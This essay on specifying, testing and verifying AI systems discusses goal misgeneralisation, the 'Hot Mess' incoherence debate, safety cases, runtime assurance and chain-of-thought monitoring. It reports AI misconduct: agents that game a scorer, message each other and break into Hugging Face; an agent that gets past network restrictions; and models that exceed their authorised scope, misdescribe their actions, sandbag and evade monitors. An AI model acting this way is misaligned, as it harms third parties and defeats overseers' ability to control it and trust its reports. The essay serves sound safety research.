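No proof can show that a requirement captures everything the owner wants, because nobody has written all of that down. Finding one unwanted behaviour that satisfies the requirement is enough to show that the requirement is wrong, but it could still be wrong however many acceptable behaviours are found.

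Some gaps are deliberate. Russell and colleagues note that a standard of good behaviour may take too much computation to apply when a system has to decide quickly, so designers may need an approximation that is faster to compute.

### Misstated and mislearned goals

The robot's designers rewarded the wrong thing. But a system can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, if that goal and the intended one led to the same behaviour during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) applies that term to cases where a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. In the paper, a system has a goal if its behaviour looks like competent pursuit of something, whether or not it has a desire or an internal representation of the goal.

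We can tell the two causes apart by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the original reward. The dumping robot scores very well, which shows that its designers misstated the goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a system that learned the wrong goal scores badly, because the reward was right and the system has stopped earning it.

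The two causes also differ in their effect on $r(D)$, the probability that a system meets its written requirement under conditions $D$. With a misstated goal, $r(D)$ can be 1 under every condition, whereas with a mislearned goal, $r(D_0)$ is high but $r(D)$ falls under conditions where the learned and stated goals lead to different behavior. A mislearned goal is therefore a robustness failure, and the system can pass as robust only if the testers left those conditions out of $U$.

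### Skill without the goal in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation experimentally. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In their best-known experiment, an agent played CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it 10 points. Nothing else earns points. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent trying to go right would earn the same reward as one trying to get the coin.

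The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. It missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. This may not mean much, since *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, suggests that its own standard agent's small advantage came from learning to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends.

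To find out what the agent had learned instead, Langosco and colleagues let it walk through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward, and the second part gave its highest estimates for positions at the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. The first part had learned the goal of moving right and the second the goal of reaching the wall, although both were trained on the same correct reward.

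The agent had trained on a wide variety of levels, in a set of games designed to teach skills that generalise. That variety taught it to handle new obstacles but did not teach it to prefer the coin to the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more often, and more randomisation helped further. This remedy is easy to apply, but developers must first think of varying the coin's position.

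*CoinRun* describes another remedy, in which an agent learned to go for the coin without receiving any reward in the changed levels. But the agent kept learning in those levels, so the method requires access to the new conditions before the agent can be trusted in them.

In another experiment, it is harder to tell whether the goal was misstated or mislearned. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. That is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to pursue the shape rather than the color, and the training reward did not specify which.

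A mislearned goal can do more damage than a loss of skill. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that earned reward by visiting coloured spheres in the right order. It could learn the order by following an expert. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did little harm. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the bot and kept collecting penalties, although it could see its own score. An agent that did nothing would have done better, scoring about zero.

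The same group found an early example in a language model, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. They showed it ten worked examples in which it had to ask a user for two unknown values before doing a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" Its instructions were to give the answer once it knew all the values, but all ten examples also fitted the rule "ask something first".

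### Accidents or consistent pursuit of a wrong goal?

These experiments show that systems can learn a wrong goal, but not how much of the failure of current language models comes from one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure something close to this. They ran models many times on the same task, usually at least 30 times, and divided the error into a consistent part and a part that varied between runs:

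$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

A score of 0 means that the model makes the same error every time, and a score of 1 means that its errors have no consistent direction. For a yes-or-no decision that an agent gets right with probability $p$, the average squared error is $1-p$, which splits into

$$1-p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

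The variance share is then $p$. The erratic refund agent, which has a 90% chance of success on every request, scores 0.9. The patchy agent, which always fails the same tenth of requests, scores 0. This is another consistency measure, but it depends only on the make-up of the errors.

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. In all settings, errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. For the science questions and the software repairs, longer attempts at the same task were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

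Model size had no such consistent effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and, less clearly, more incoherent on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. The larger of these models reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

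Hägele and colleagues concluded that capable AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. RobertM disputes this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique. He objects that incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how large the errors are. If an erratic agent improves from 50% to 99% accuracy, its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.99 on the squared-error measure, even though it fails far less often and both bias and variance have shrunk. He also points out that bias can come from lack of ability. A model that doesn't know a fact may give the same wrong answer 30 times without pursuing any goal.

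RobertM argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. In replies to *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, members of the research team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that parts of their blog post were sloppy, and they revised the post. They maintained that the link between coherence and task length is extremely robust, and that secret scheming would show up as bias because the model would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. The claim about scheming is true if the test gives the model a chance to act on its goal.

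*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions how to interpret the link between longer reasoning and more scattered answers. Perhaps short chains of reasoning can make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while long chains can do so for more. The questions would then cause the extra scatter in longer attempts, whichever model answered them. This explanation fits the comparison between attempts at the same question, and the experiments don't rule it out.

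The correlation with length is therefore fairly secure for these models and tasks, but its cause isn't, and neither is any forecast about much more capable systems. The study also had little chance of finding misstated goals, because Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with clear right answers and believed that the training objectives for those tasks were not meaningfully misstated. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what its designers intended. They expect the first part and the variance to shrink towards zero as models improve, and they worry that the second part will come to dominate where an objective is poorly specified. Their revised post therefore recommends more research on misspecified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in an unintended way.

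### What greater reliability changes

Reliability work aims to reduce the variance. In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues averaged $E$ answers from o4-mini to each science question. The variance fell in proportion to $1/E$, but the bias did not change. If the bias contributes 0.01 to the error and the variance 0.09, averaging nine answers cuts the total from 0.10 to 0.02, half of which is bias. With more averaging, almost all of the remaining error would be bias.

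For single decisions, making an agent follow its requirement more reliably usually reduces errors, even when the requirement is slightly wrong. Suppose a shop's written refund rule matches what the manager wants on 95% of requests, and an agent follows the rule 80% of the time. The only options are a refund or a refusal, so breaking the rule on one of the other 5% gives the right result. The agent makes the wrong decision on 19% of requests because it breaks a correct rule, and on 4% because it follows the rule when the rule is wrong. If it always followed the rule, the first kind of error would disappear and the second would rise to 5%, so the total error rate would fall from 23% to 5%.

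The trade-off from greater reliability is worse when harm requires many correct steps in a row. Small error rates per step cause most long tasks to fail, including those that serve an unwanted goal, so an agent reliable enough to finish the useful tasks will usually finish the harmful ones too. Engineers have good reasons to remove these errors, but doing so also removes a protection against the unwanted goal. More reliable copies of the same model also all repeat the same unwanted behaviour, though a repeated error is easier to reproduce and investigate once somebody has noticed it.

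### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation was meant to measure how well each agent could find and exploit weaknesses, and a program scored the results. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, many agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible and looked for ways to make the scorer accept an invalid solution. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged messages, and around 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

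Early coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records for the research organisation METR, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they found that the agents' main motive was to understand how the scorer worked.

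The investigation has serious limits. The records were far too large for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the team's admission in its report that it might not have noticed if that model had lied in its analysis.

If the finding is right, the agents used great skill to satisfy the scorer, which was only a stand-in for what OpenAI wanted to learn. It is less clear whether training misstated the goal or the agents mislearned it. If OpenAI had rewarded any solution that a scorer accepted, the agents were doing what training had taught them, but if it had rewarded only honest solutions, they had learned a different goal from the one it rewarded. Outsiders can't apply the test of Langosco and colleagues without knowing how the training reward would have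 rated this behaviour. METR has called for investigations, preferably by independent researchers, of how such motives arise from training and deployment.

The incident also bears on the Hot Mess debate. Hundreds of agents worked for days towards the same unintended end, which doesn't look like a series of unrelated accidents. It shows that agents can keep pursuing an unwanted goal over a long task, though one incident can't overturn a statistical trend, and Hägele and colleagues had specifically warned about reward hacking.

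The second case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in OpenAI's tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

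It had also become better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes an improvement in "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance an agent's ability to push through obstacles with the need to stay within its permitted scope. A buyer who measured only completed tasks might have thought the new model was more reliable than the old one.

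GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet all of its requirements, because it failed OpenAI's requirement about scope. A requirement that covered only task completion would have missed the problem. The evidence comes from press reports of OpenAI's own tests, and without failure rates it is hard to tell how large the change was. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause.

### Would limits on harm be enough?

A common reply is that people don't need to write down the whole goal. They can state what a system must never do, prove or test that it never does it, and accept some imperfection in the rest. The refund limit is one example, and Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme, builds on the same idea.

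The reply has a good argument behind it. A full statement of the goal has to be right in both directions, because the shop loses money if the rule is too generous and cheats customers if it is too strict. A limit has to be right in only one direction. If $H$ is the set of harmful outcomes and $B$ is the set that the limit blocks, safety requires only

$$H \subseteq B.$$

The shop can set the limit well below the point at which a refund becomes harmful, without knowing exactly where that point is. The limit also works whether the agent's goal is misstated, mislearned or correct.

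However, a limit that is easy to check may allow a lot of harm. Suppose the shop's average order costs $60 and the agent handles 1,000 requests a day. If total payments for each order are capped at its price, an agent with the wrong goal could still pay out about $60,000 a day. Adding a daily limit of $5,000 would cap that loss, but on a day when honest customers were owed $6,000, some would have to wait for staff to intervene.

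The system also has to obey the limit, and telling it about the limit may not be enough. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1, in simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. In some tests, the model attacked unlisted targets even though its instructions explicitly put everything not on a list out of bounds. Sometimes the model recognised in its reasoning that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had expressly forbidden it.

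The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. Even so, the limit was about as clear as a written limit can be, and stating it was easier than getting the model to follow it.

Enforcing limits outside the model is safer, as with the filter in ordinary code that let no secrets through, but the enforcement can have gaps. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got past network restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. "No internet access" is a much simpler requirement than "refund every entitled customer", but it still failed because the network did not block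 all access as assumed.

Some harms are also as hard to define as the goal itself. A program can add up payments, but it can't easily determine whether the agent has misled a customer about her rights or wrongly refused her a refund.

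## Can one system be built to meet all three, and at what cost?

The shop can't completely define its goal or prove that a language model will pursue it. But it can build a refund system from several parts, prove that some of them work, test others and monitor the rest. Engineers have developed three approaches of this kind. Runtime assurance puts a verified check around an unverified component. Guaranteed Safe AI adds a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. A safety case combines proofs, tests and monitoring in a single argument.

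### A checked action and a safe fallback

In runtime assurance, a technique from control engineering, a complicated component that nobody can verify proposes each action. A small verified program, the monitor, checks it. If the action fails the check, a simple backup controller carries out a safe one instead.

Suppose a neural network drives a warehouse cart towards a wall. Let $d$ be the distance to the wall, $v$ the cart's speed and $b$ the deceleration that the brakes can deliver. The cart can still stop in time if

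$$d \;\ge\; \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

Every half second, the network outputs a proposed command for the cart to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. The monitor calculates the distance and speed that would result and checks whether they satisfy the inequality. If they don't, the cart brakes.

Suppose $b$ is 2 metres per second squared, and the cart is 3 metres from the wall, moving at 3 metres per second. It needs 2.25 metres to stop, so it is still safe. The network proposes holding the cart's speed. Half a second later, the cart would be 1.5 metres from the wall and would still need 2.25 metres to stop, so the monitor rejects the proposal. After half a second of braking, the cart is 1.75 metres from the wall, moving at 2 metres per second, and needs only 1 metre to stop.

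A short proof shows that the cart never hits the wall, whatever the network proposes. The inequality holds at the start, and the monitor approves an action only if the inequality will still hold afterwards. Braking also preserves it, because each metre of braking shortens both the distance to the wall and the stopping distance by one metre. The inequality therefore holds at every step.

This makes the safety limit easy to verify and robust to anything that goes wrong inside the network, including an attack on it, but not to a wet floor. If a wet floor halves the assumed deceleration, a cart that starts braking 3 metres from the wall at 3 metres per second hits it at 1.7 metres per second. Engineers could assume the weaker braking from the start, but the monitor would then allow at most 2.4 metres per second at that distance instead of 3.5, even when the floor is dry.

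Runtime assurance does not make the cart's deliveries more reliable. If the network always steered toward the wall, runtime assurance would prevent a crash, but the cart would never deliver a parcel.

For the refund agent, the natural fallback is to pass the request to staff. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like an untrusted account's, with checks the agent can't waive. The approach depends on the fallback being safe. Stopping was safe for a single Waymo car, but not when hundreds of them stopped during a power cut.

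### The verifier tax

Safeguards can block most of an agent's unsafe actions without getting it to finish the job safely. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carried out transactions on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. This result is known as the verifier tax.

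Both figures can be true. If an agent tries ten unsafe actions during a task and the monitor has an independent 94% chance of catching each one, at least one gets through in 46% of tasks. Even a perfect monitor can't produce safe completions by itself. Suppose an agent completes 60 out of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 40 of those 60. If the monitor blocks every violation, 20 safe completions remain, unless the agent responds to a block by finding a permitted way to finish.

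The 5% therefore reflects the agents' own ability as well as the effect of checking them. "Tax" may be a misleading name, since an agent that could rarely complete a task within the rules had few safe completions to lose. The finding also rests on a single study, which Dantas and colleagues rate at moderate risk of bias because it used a curated benchmark and nobody has replicated it. Errors in τ-bench's answer key, like those in its airline tasks, might have lowered the figure further.

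Dantas and colleagues recommend the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. For a shop, this is a better measure of a safeguard than the share of unsafe actions it blocks. If staff finish the blocked requests, customers may not suffer, but the shop pays for both the agent and the staff.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The proof about the cart depends on an assumption about its brakes. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to state such assumptions in a mathematical model and calculate what follows from them. Their approach has three components:

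- a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the model, in a form that others can audit.

In the shop, the safety specification might be that the expected loss from refunds on missing parcels stays below $500 a day. The world model would include the faulty return scanner. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refund requests a day, averaging $60 each, and the scanner wrongly records a missing parcel as returned in at most 0.5% of requests. The verifier multiplies these numbers and gets an expected loss of at most $300 a day, so the system passes.

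If the scanner's true error rate is 2%, the certificate is still mathematically correct, but the shop may lose $1,200 a day. A cautious engineer could put 2% in the model from the start. The system would then fail verification, and the shop would have to change it, for example by having staff check a random 60% of the parcels before the agent pays. That would cut the expected loss to $480 a day, but staff would have to check 600 parcels a day.

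Dalrymple and colleagues accept guarantees of different strengths. The strongest is a formal proof that the system satisfies its specification for all inputs, relative to the world model. A weaker one is a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation. If neither is available, they would accept an estimate of such a bound that approaches the right value as the verifier uses more computing power. That estimate may still be far off when the shop has to make a decision.

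There is a good case against relying on tests alone. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. An attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a system that recognises a test might behave well only during it. A model of the system's surroundings could, in principle, support conclusions about situations that testing never covered. It would also let a society choose an acceptable frequency for accidents of each size and require developers to show that their systems stay below it.

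Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers had a deeper theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports their point that theory can do what trial and error can't. But a bridge designer has to model loads, wind and steel, while the shop would have to model customers, some of whom will study the refund system and change their behaviour to exploit it.

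The main objection is that nobody can model the world well enough. Guaranteed Safe AI requires a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI itself to create unprecedented situations, so they don't assume that the future will resemble the past. They reply that a model doesn't have to be exact, because it can overestimate the possible harms, as in the 2% scanner model, or the verifier can work with many models at once. These approaches work when engineers know roughly what might go wrong, but they don't help with a kind of harm that none of the models include. The verifier can also approve fewer useful actions as engineers allow for more possibilities.

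A safety specification is also hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" and "cause" are difficult to formalise, although there are theoretical proposals for both. They suggest defining harm separately for each use, or using several specifications in case one is wrong. If the shop blocks every action that violates any of three specifications, it is less likely to miss a harmful one. But if each specification forbids 5% of harmless actions, independently of the others, the three together forbid about 14%.

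The guarantee applies to a whole system, including ordinary software and hardware around the AI. The verifier could therefore check a plan that a language model proposes, or prove something about a small controller, without analysing the language model's weights. This avoids much of the difficulty of proving anything about large networks, but the world model becomes the difficult part, because it has to describe the consequences of each plan.

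Dalrymple worked at ARIA, a British government research funder that set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop such tools. So far, proofs of this kind exist only for small systems with precisely defined safe states, not for a language-model agent's whole task. Dalrymple and colleagues also argued that systems with such guarantees could remain competitive with those without them, but there is still little evidence for this.

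Many researchers would rather fund work other than Guaranteed Safe AI. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 research areas by how much they would reduce severe harm and how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. They rated practical evaluation and monitoring above theoretical work. However, the two-year limit puts long research programmes at a disadvantage, and only three to nine people rated each of the top five areas, so the ranking is weak evidence against Guaranteed Safe AI.

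### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the aerospace and car industries have since adopted them. A safety case can use proofs where they exist and tests elsewhere, so it applies more widely than Guaranteed Safe AI but is easier to do badly.

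Suppose the shop wants to argue that its refund agent is safe enough to run without staff approval. The argument might need all four claims below. The last column gives the shop's estimate of the probability that each claim is false.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Total payments for an order never exceed its price | Formal proof about the payment code | 1% |
| Fewer than 1 ordinary decision in 10,000 is wrong | 30,000 tests without a failure | 5% |
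| No tool failure or fraud causes more than ten wrong refunds a day | Tests with broken tools and adaptive attackers | 10% |
| Staff can stop the agent within an hour of a serious fault | Monitoring and practice drills | 2% |

The probability that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of the doubts, or 18%, whether or not the claims are independent. The table also shows that the claim about tool failures and fraud accounts for more than half of the doubt, so the shop should work on that one first. But the sum covers only the claims that somebody thought to include. All four could be true and the agent could still be unacceptable if it misleads customers about their rights.

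A safety case shows which evidence supports each property of a system. It doesn't itself make the system more reliable or robust, but a gap in the evidence may lead the developer to improve the system. Pan and colleagues recommend a similar document, a "reliability case", which also lists the events that make its evidence out of date, such as a new model or a change to the agent's tools.

AI researchers took up the idea in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) listed four kinds of argument developers could make: that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to prevent one, that the system is trustworthy despite its abilities, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

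As models improve, it gets harder to argue that they are safe because they are unable to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe, underperform on purpose in tests and undermine monitoring. Good test results would be weak evidence for such a model unless the developer could also show that it wasn't underperforming on purpose or undermining monitoring.

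Specialists in industrial safety think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most work on AI safety cases concentrates on the decision to release a finished model. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced the risks at each stage of design, not merely because test aircraft didn't crash. Similarly, a developer's safety case should cover choices about the training data and the model's architecture, and should stay in use until the developer retires the system.

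Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They see the same worry in AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That fairly describes good practice, but a company that writes its own safety case and wants to release its product will always have a reason to do it badly.

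### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines called "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". They address development, as Feakins and colleagues had wanted, but only the reinforcement learning stage. They don't cover a model's later use inside or outside the company.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of safeguards. To improve the model's behaviour, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track whether the model recognises that someone is testing it. To contain the model, they should let it attack its own isolated environment and repair any weaknesses it finds. To monitor it, they should keep records that nobody can alter and use a live alarm that pauses the run and alerts staff.

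OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unfamiliar behaviour. That is reasonable, but it means the guidelines are closer to a list of good practices than to an argument that a particular training run is safe.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks fully implementing the list would be far better than current practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the reliance on listing risks one by one, and he wants OpenAI to treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. The guidelines require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and he would also give the board and technical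 staff vetoes.

The same post quotes a more basic objection from Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI assumes the training must take place and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan would allow training only with a guarantee that it won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. If a company can't give that guarantee and still train well, he considers that the company's problem. Current methods can't support an absolute guarantee, so taking him literally would stop most of this training. A limit on the probability and size of the damage would be more workable, but OpenAI would then have to publish numbers.

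By November, OpenAI had started to use safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that these and other new requirements slow the company's releases. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and uses several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. As with agents that check one another, the layers help less if they tend to fail together, and a model that is good at hacking might defeat both the isolation and the monitoring in the same attempt.

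OpenAI has also let outsiders examine some of its claims. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months to assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

- OpenAI's training didn't encourage subversion.
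- Strong tests don't elicit it.
- Models haven't attempted it in internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

The safety-case method has the strength that these claims can be checked separately, but Apollo's review has limits. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. And Apollo will be assessing the claim about detecting a model's reasoning while such detection is becoming harder.

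### Less visible reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Language models such as GPT-6 Astra write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use a second AI system to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. A model's monitorability is how well such monitoring can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. Monitorability is an important part of verifiability because nobody can formally verify a model of this size.

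OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. When OpenAI's researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose in tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. The researchers found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary text, so the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

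Astra also has much more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought. This makes it harder to monitor, because a model that can choose how its reasoning looks can leave out the part that would reveal misbehavior. Forkast reports that the score for this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%, and describes the change as an improvement.

OpenAI reports that Astra improved in other respects. It resists jailbreaks and prompt injections significantly better than Sol and more often stays within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If these claims are right, Astra is more robust and better behaved than Sol but harder for both insiders and outsiders to check.

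The drop in flags is harder to interpret because monitorability also fell. Fewer flags are good evidence of better behaviour only if the monitors catch violations as reliably as before. If two models misbehaved equally often, but monitors caught 80% of one model's violations and 40% of the other's, the second model would get half as many flags. Lower monitorability probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because OpenAI's monitors examine actions as well as reasoning, and actions are harder to hide.

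Several AI safety experts are alarmed that a design choice in Astra could make the problem worse in later models. Astra uses a looped transformer, a network that passes its internal calculations through the same layers several times before it writes the next piece of text. This can make a model more efficient, but it also lets more of the computation happen outside the chain of thought. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard.

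Training can also damage the evidence of how a model reasons. If a grading program penalises a model for writing "I will cheat on this test" in its chain of thought, the model may learn either to stop cheating or just to stop writing the sentence. OpenAI's guidelines for training therefore recommend hiding the chain of thought from automated graders. Developers who follow this advice give up one way of correcting bad reasoning so that they can still see it.

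According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures because the company calculates them with internal software, and its chief scientist concedes that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories.

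### The price in accuracy, computing power and time

Making a system more robust can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose the shop's agent can judge whether a coat is unworn from either a warehouse inspector's note, which is right 85% of the time, or 100 weak clues in the wording of the customer's message. Each clue is a number that averages +0.2 for an unworn coat and −0.2 for a worn one, with a standard deviation of 1. If the clues are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time.

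A fraudster who knows the clues can write a message that shifts each of them by 0.4. The average for a worn coat then equals the average for an unworn one, and the agent accepts 97.7% of these messages. The inspector's note is still right 85% of the time, so an agent that ignores the wording is safer against fraud but makes more than six times as many mistakes on honest requests. It makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 13% of requests come from such fraudsters.

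Adversarial training can make a classifier more robust to attack but less accurate on ordinary inputs. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested it on a standard collection of small images, letting an attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255. It raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reported 73.7% under attack and 93.7% on unaltered images. By then, developers had used more computing power and training data to recover most of the lost accuracy on unaltered images, but attacks still succeeded on many images.

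Training a network so that tools can verify it involves a similar trade-off. The 2026 verification competition included two classifiers trained this way, and the winning tool could prove less about the more accurate one.

One drawback of making language models more robust is that they may refuse harmless requests. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones, so a new model can improve on both measures. Astra might have been more useful still without the extra training, though, so this doesn't show that robustness had no drawback. OpenAI also trained Astra so that it can apply stricter limits to users the company flagged as high-risk. The shop could similarly rely on the inspector's note only for customers with a suspicious history, which would spare most honest customers the extra errors.

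Monitoring takes computing power. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation that involves tools for models at Sol's level or above. Small classifiers examine the model's internal activity for every piece of text it generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives the amount as about 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share of its total computing is monitored. If it were half, the overall overhead would be about 10%.

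Unlike runtime assurance, this kind of monitoring may not raise the alarm until after an action has happened. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. A refund agent handling 1,000 requests a day at $60 each could pay out about $2,500 in that hour. An hour may be far too long for a language model that can break into other companies' computers, so the network restrictions have to hold in the meantime.

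Meeting these requirements can also cause delays. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these changes to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company had earlier withdrawn a long-running model from its own staff after failures that its tests hadn't anticipated, and restored limited access only after adding new tests and monitoring of whole tasks. A company accepts such delays alone while its competitors keep working, which is one reason OpenAI gives for wanting common standards.

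### Designs that serve more than one property

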